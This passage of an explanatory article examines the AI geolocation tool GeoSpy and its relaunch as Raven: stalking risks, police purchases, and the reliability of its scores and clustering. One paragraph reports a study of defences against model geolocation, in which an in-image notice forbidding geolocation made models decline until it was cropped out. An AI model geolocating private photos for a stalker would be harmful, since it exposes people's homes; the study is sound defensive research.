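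They also present the option of running Pinpoint privately as an advantage for organisations with confidential pictures, but it makes misuse harder to control. A company that runs a tool on its own servers can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Nobody can do that for a copy on a stranger's computer, or take the copy back. Graylark was able to close GeoSpy within a day because it had never given users the model.

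### Whether closing one tool helps

Three months after the closure, Willison (2025) got OpenAI's o3 model to work out a photo's location with only a one-sentence request and a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription (*Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*). He first had to switch off ChatGPT's memory, because the model would otherwise use details from his earlier conversations.

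General models could already do this before GeoSpy closed, as GPT-4o's results in the 2024 university test showed. They have since come close to the best human players. In the comparison Georgia Tech describes, the best model reached 90% accuracy and the team of expert GeoGuessr players reached 96%. One of those experts, the reigning world champion Radu Casapu, thinks perhaps only a handful of players can still beat the top models.

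Chatbot companies try to control what people do with their tools instead of who may use them. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told the PCMag reporter Emily Forlini that the company trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, has safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitors for abuse. These measures would help if someone uploaded a portrait and asked who it was, but a stalker usually knows that already. The photo that gives away a home may show only an empty street seen from a window, and a stalker's request to locate it looks the same as one from a tourist or a journalist, so stricter refusals that blocked more stalkers would also block more fact-checkers.

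Zhang and colleagues built a geolocation system, Geo-Detective, that was about 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than o3 alone and answered "unknown" less than half as often. They also tested four ways people could protect their own pictures. A visible notice in the picture forbidding geolocation worked very well, because the models declined to answer. But the notice works only if the model detects and follows it, and a stalker can crop it out. A specialised system that returns only coordinates, like PIGEON, isn't trained to follow instructions in a picture. The other three defences worked less well against Geo-Detective than against the general models alone.

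Specialised tools also remain publicly available. GeoSeer, a competitor, advertises immediate registration and a free plan on its website. Someone Graylark turned away in 2025 could therefore find a substitute, though perhaps a worse one. Silverman wrote in Indicator that GeoSpy was the most effective AI geolocation tool he had tested.

Closing the free GeoSpy probably only slightly reduced the risk of strangers finding someone's city. It removed one convenient site and perhaps deterred people who wouldn't look for another. Keeping Superbolt away from the public matters more, because a chatbot is a much weaker substitute for finding an exact address. Graylark never offered Superbolt in the free version, so the most dangerous part of its technology was already restricted before January 2025.

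Restricting the product to approved customers also does not stop those customers from misusing it. Cooper Quintin, a security researcher at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told 404 Media that he saw a big difference between police using GeoSpy on evidence from a serious crime and using it in bulk to build a location database or gather intelligence on people not suspected of anything. He also feared that wrong results could lead to wrongful arrests. Preventing both problems would require rules on when officers may search a photo and how they must check the result.

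## Sale to police and the relaunch as Raven

At least one police force was interested in GeoSpy before Graylark closed the free site. In October 2024, an official in the Robbery-Homicide division of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) wrote to the company: "Let's start with one seat/license (me)". 404 Media obtained the email through a public records request. Its report on the email, published on 13 August 2025, was the first to name a police agency with a clear interest in the tool.

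The official wrote shortly before Graylark announced Superbolt, when the public tool gave only a rough location. Heinen had already told users that the public site was just a demo, so it is unclear which product the official wanted. Heinen had posted the original GeoSpy on Reddit in 2023 as a side project. heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* describes GeoSpy as developed specifically for public authorities and launched in 2024, which may be true of the paid version. 404 Media reported in January 2025 that Graylark was marketing the tool to police and government agencies.

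### The first confirmed purchases

Heinen later posted a photo of himself demonstrating GeoSpy in a room with a law-enforcement agency's logo. The logo was hidden, but 404 Media thought its shield resembled that of the Secret Service. The Secret Service said the demonstration had taken place at its Miami field office but was for local law enforcement. Local agencies did not respond to requests for comment.

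In February 2026, 404 Media reported on internal police emails showing that the LAPD and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access to GeoSpy and planned to use it in criminal investigations. These were the first confirmed police purchases. Someone from the Sheriff's Office may have attended the Miami demonstration, but that is a guess.

The Sheriff's Office described its use of GeoSpy as a pilot run by its Cyber Crimes Bureau. It said in an email that early tests suggested the tool could help develop leads "by identifying geospatial and temporal patterns". This description is odd because GeoSpy locates one photo at a time, and a pattern over time requires several, such as a month of a suspect's social media posts. The wording may be loose, but if the bureau was following people's movements through their photos, that would be a much broader use than locating one piece of evidence.

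Graylark suggests that it has far more customers than these two. In *Unlock the Power of AI Image intelligence*, a sales page for GeoSpy Pro, the company claims that more than 1,000 organisations trust the product and that it processes more than 200,000 images a day. "Trust" could cover paying customers, trial accounts or organisations whose staff once used the free site. If 1,000 organisations accounted for all the images, each would submit about 200 a day, far more than most detectives would need. Automated searches by businesses could explain the volume. The free site could also explain it if the figure dates from before the closure, because the public alone ran about 120,000 searches a day at the peak.

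According to the same page, customers can use GeoSpy Pro through a website, through a connection to their own software, or on their own computers. Installing it locally suits agencies that can't send evidence to an outside company. It may also make misuse harder for Graylark to notice, because searches need not pass through Graylark's servers. The agency would then have to keep and check its own records.

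### The trafficking case and Heinen's reasons

Heinen explained why he chose police and government customers in an August 2025 post on GeoSpy's website. Friends had urged him to make money from the free users, and some people asked why the company was giving up potentially millions of dollars in easy revenue. He had been asking users what they did with the tool, and their answers ranged from cheating at GeoGuessr to recovering assets and catching fugitives. He wrote that he saw the most impact in law enforcement, though the company had other markets, and that a company has to focus to succeed. He didn't mention the stalking requests or the questions from 404 Media that immediately preceded the closure.

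He says the story that affected him most is the trafficking rescue in the Midwest. GeoSpy estimated an area from a live stream filmed in a moving car, and cameras that record passing licence plates then detected the car.

Bee Maps's interview with Heinen gives a shorter version, in which the police start from a photograph. The two versions are consistent if the photograph was a still from the live stream. Both apparently come from Heinen, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

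The police must have relied heavily on the plate readers to find the car. At 50 km/h, a car can drive from the centre of a circle with a 25 km radius to its edge in half an hour, so an estimate of that size would soon be out of date. The police therefore had to act quickly or search the readers' stored records. They also needed the plate number or a good description of the car, and Heinen doesn't explain how they got it. GeoSpy could still have been essential, because without its estimate the police might not have known which local authorities to call.

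The case is a good argument for letting police use image geolocation, since a rough estimate was enough and a person's safety was at stake. It is a weaker argument for closing the tool to everyone else, because GeoSpy was still free when Heinen heard the story, and public access evidently hadn't prevented the rescue. He excluded the public because he thinks a small team should concentrate on its most valuable customers, which is a business judgement.

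### Two arrests in 20 minutes

GeoSpy's *Catching a Fugitive in 20 Minutes* (2025) describes another success. A man wanted on drug and firearms charges posted a photo of a car to his Instagram Story. The photo had no GPS data, and the new housing development it showed was missing from Street View and recent satellite imagery. GeoSpy returned a street address within seconds, and a "major metropolitan police department" arrested the man within 20 minutes. The post quotes the detectives as saying, "It was the exact hit."

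The post shows the fugitive's photo side by side with an image from GeoSpy's database, so the company apparently had a picture of the street even though Google didn't. That is plausible, because a dashboard camera can film a new street long before a Street View car gets there. The case would then fit the rule that a matching system can only find places in its database, and it would show the value of recent reference images.

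The photo's address also shows only where the car was when the photo was taken. The fugitive could have taken the picture days earlier or outside a stranger's house. The company says the photo was the detectives' only clue, in which case they were lucky that he was still nearby. It also says officers set out with a "verified location" but does not explain who verified it or how. If the 20 minutes included the search, the check, the drive and the arrest, there was little time for a careful check.

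Graylark tells a similar story on Raven's website, *From pixels to intelligence* (2026). An unnamed deputy chief of a state bureau of investigation credits the software with helping to catch a dangerous fugitive "in under 20 minutes from a single window photograph". The time is about the same, but the agency is a state bureau instead of a city police force, and the picture involves a window instead of a car. These may be two arrests, or one whose details changed in the retelling. Graylark withholds the names and investigative details under agreements with the agencies, so outsiders can't look for the court records.

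### The video about immigrants in Los Angeles

404 Media reported that, around the time the LAPD's interest became public, Heinen shared a video about using GeoSpy in relation to undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, specifically Los Angeles. Sanctuary cities limit the help their officials give to federal immigration authorities, so the video promoted the tool for a purpose that Los Angeles restricts.

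The campaign group UltraViolet responded with a petition, *No dangerous AI for LAPD*, to Mayor Karen Bass and the police chief, Jim McDonnell. It asks them to stop the department from buying GeoSpy and to resist further AI tools that haven't been thoroughly vetted. UltraViolet's main worry is that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, could gain access through the LAPD to surveillance tools meant for local police.

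The petition is more strongly worded than 404 Media's article. According to UltraViolet, the video shows how to use the tool to "retaliate against undocumented immigrants". The petition says in one place that the LAPD "has been found to be collaborating with ICE", but in another only that critics have accused it of doing so. Neither the petition nor the LAPD email shows that anyone at the department used GeoSpy for immigration enforcement. The one official whose division is known worked on robberies and homicides.

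Still, the concern does not depend on what that official intended. GeoSpy analyses a photo of a house in the same way whether the person who lives there is a murder suspect or an undocumented immigrant. A police department that wants to allow one use and forbid the other needs a rule about who may search and for which cases, and records that show whether officers follow it. If the LAPD didn't have GeoSpy, ICE couldn't use the department's account, but it could still buy its own, since Graylark sells to government agencies.

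Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide*, a report on geolocation by general vision-language models, lists tracking, identification and gendered threats among the privacy risks. It also warns that the same capability can serve harmless and harmful purposes. Tracking is a particular concern when police have access, because they can combine a photo's location with records that ordinary users don't have, such as licence-plate readings. That combination reportedly saved someone in the trafficking case, but it would work just as well for tracking a protester who posted a picture from a car.

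### What a purchase leaves unknown

The emails show that two large agencies paid for GeoSpy and planned to use it in investigations. It is unclear how many photos their officers have searched, how often the results were wrong, whether anyone audits the searches and whether any of them led to an arrest. The accounts of successful cases come from Graylark and don't name the agencies, so they can't be tied to Los Angeles or Miami-Dade.

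The number of arrests alone would be a poor measure of how well the tool works. Suppose, as an invented example, that officers run 200 searches in a year, visit 40 of the suggested addresses and make 10 arrests. The company could truthfully advertise 10 successes. But the officers would also have gone to 30 addresses without making an arrest, and some of the people there may have had nothing to do with the case. To judge the tool, the department would need to know what happened at those addresses and how many of the other 160 results were wrong or not worth following up.

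An audit could provide this information if officers recorded the case number, the photo, every suggested location and the result of the later check for each search. The case number would help supervisors find searches unconnected to an investigation. The other records would show how often the tool ranked the right place first, ranked it lower or missed it. The Miami-Dade pilot would have been a good time to collect this data, before the agency came to rely on the tool.

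### The relaunch

Graylark dates the new name to April 2026 and announced Raven as GeoSpy's successor on 12 May. TechIntelPro's *Graylark Technologies Launches Raven Visual Intelligence Platform* (2026), an article based on the company's press release, lists four main functions: geolocation, street-level targeting, vehicle identification and automated scene analysis. The software is supposed to work with poor material such as blurry security footage, screenshots and night-time video. The announcement cites major city police departments, international security organisations and corporate security teams as existing users but doesn't name any of them.

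On Raven's website, Graylark promises the "same model", the same team and the same work under a new name, while in the announcement Heinen says that GeoSpy "was just about finding locations, but Raven does a lot more". Both can be true if the company kept the geolocation model and added other tools. Even vehicle identification wasn't entirely new, since a December 2024 teaser for GeoSpy Vision had already shown the software naming the make and year of a pickup truck.

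The added functions can help police with many pictures for which GeoSpy's original geolocation function would have been little use. A detective with footage from a shop's security camera usually knows where the camera is but may not know which car drove past. If the number plate is unreadable, the car's make, model and year can narrow a search through other cameras' footage.

The table shows how Graylark presents the main functions on Raven's website.

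| Function | What the investigator gets | Example on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Find Region, the new name for geoestimation | Ranked regions | A coffee cup on a balcony with blurred trees behind it: Austin, Texas, within about 15 miles |
| Street Targeting | Ranked exact locations | A Lexus parked on a street lined with palm trees: an address in Las Vegas, first of 10 candidates |
| CarID | Ranked makes, models and years | The blurred corner of a rear bumper: a 2014 Chevrolet Silverado 2500, eighth of 10 candidates |
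| Case management | A shared map of results, tips and the investigator's own pins | A burglary in Miami: six sources in two clusters |

The radius in the balcony example is about 24 km, close to the upper end of the range Graylark gave for the free GeoSpy, which is consistent with the statement that the model is the same. Street Targeting appears to have the same function as Superbolt, and one panel lists its precision as within 3 metres. As with GeoSpy, the site lists no success rates.

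The announcement also says Raven is designed to understand the physical world "rather than just matching pixels to a database". But Raven still seems to depend on stored reference material. The website describes geoestimation as a vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image in small patches) whose results are "matched against a global reference library".

The statements about night-time video also come without test results. Published systems such as MegaLoc do much worse on night photos than on ordinary ones. Video can help because a system can compare several frames and use the clearest. A dark or blurred frame may also show enough of a car to identify its model even when the street is unrecognisable.

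### Percentages that are not probabilities

Raven shows a percentage next to many of its results, and an investigator could easily mistake it for the chance that the result is correct. In one panel on the website, the software locates a photo of an empty driveway in Austin and lists four neighbourhoods: South Lamar at 94%, Zilker at 87%, Bouldin Creek at 81% and Barton Hills at 76%. The driveway can be in only one of them, but the percentages add up to 338%, so they can't be the probabilities that each neighbourhood is correct.

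They are more likely to be similarity scores like those in GeoSpy's developer documentation. The panel may also be a designer's illustration rather than a real search, since its coordinates are the ones reference works usually give for Austin as a whole. But an officer who learned to read Raven from this page could easily conclude that the driveway was almost certainly in South Lamar.

In the balcony example, the result is a "90% match" and four of the five estimates fall in the same region. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the model doesn't rate Texas and, say, northern Australia as equally likely. But all five estimates come from the same model and the same picture, so if the model misidentifies the trees as a Texan species, most of the estimates will probably reflect that mistake.

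In the vehicle example, the result depended on the person using the software. The website labels the Silverado "operator-selected" and ranks it eighth, so the investigator apparently passed over seven candidates that the software ranked as more similar. The investigator may have known something else about the truck or noticed a detail in the picture. Someone who accepted the first result would have searched for a different vehicle. The site does not show whether the investigator's choice was right.

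### Combining the results on one map

Raven adds case management, which the original GeoSpy lacked. Investigators collect photo locations, vehicle identifications, tips and their own pins in a shared case. The software groups those that are close together and ranks the groups by distance, confidence and recency. In an example on the website, the top lead is an address in Miami's Little Havana with two sources 8 metres apart, one based on a location and the other on a vehicle. A looser group of three sources, 142 metres across, gets a medium rating. A target address supported only by an investigator's pin gets a low rating.

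Grouping can be a sensible way to handle uncertain results, because wrong guesses tend to scatter while correct ones fall in the same place. How well it works depends on how many guesses go into it. Suppose an investigator has six photos from a district of 100 km², and the software suggests 10 addresses for each. There are 15 ways to pair two of the photos and 100 ways to pair their suggested addresses, which makes 1,500 pairs of addresses. If all the addresses are wrong and spread evenly over the district, the expected number of pairs within 142 metres of each other is:

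1,500 × π × 0.142² / 100 ≈ 0.95

So the map would show about one close pair by chance. If the software used only the top address for each photo, there would be 15 pairs and the expected number would fall to about 0.01. Graylark says Raven groups the "confident" results, which should reduce the number of accidental groups. The size of the reduction depends on where the company sets the confidence cutoff and whether scores from different photos are comparable.

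A distance of 8 metres is much harder to explain by chance. Even with all 1,500 pairs, only about 0.003 accidental pairs would be expected that close together. This assumes that the errors are independent, but they often aren't. Two photos of the same house can both match the same lookalike house in another street, which would put two sources in almost exactly the same wrong place on the map.

Measuring such short distances also makes little sense for a region estimate. The burglary example includes a Find Region result for Miami with a score of 94%. If that result has a margin of error of about 15 miles, as in the balcony example, a pin a few metres from its centre is no better supported than one several miles away. The software would have to treat the result as a large area instead of a point, and the website doesn't state whether it does.

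An investigator's pin may mark an established location, such as a suspect's registered home, or only a place the investigator suspects. A photo result near a suspected address supports the suspicion only if the investigator did not choose that photo or result because it fitted. With 10 candidates per photo, the investigator has some room to choose. Raven could reduce this problem by recording whether the pin was placed before or after the investigator saw the results, and by keeping rejected candidates visible to whoever reviews the case.
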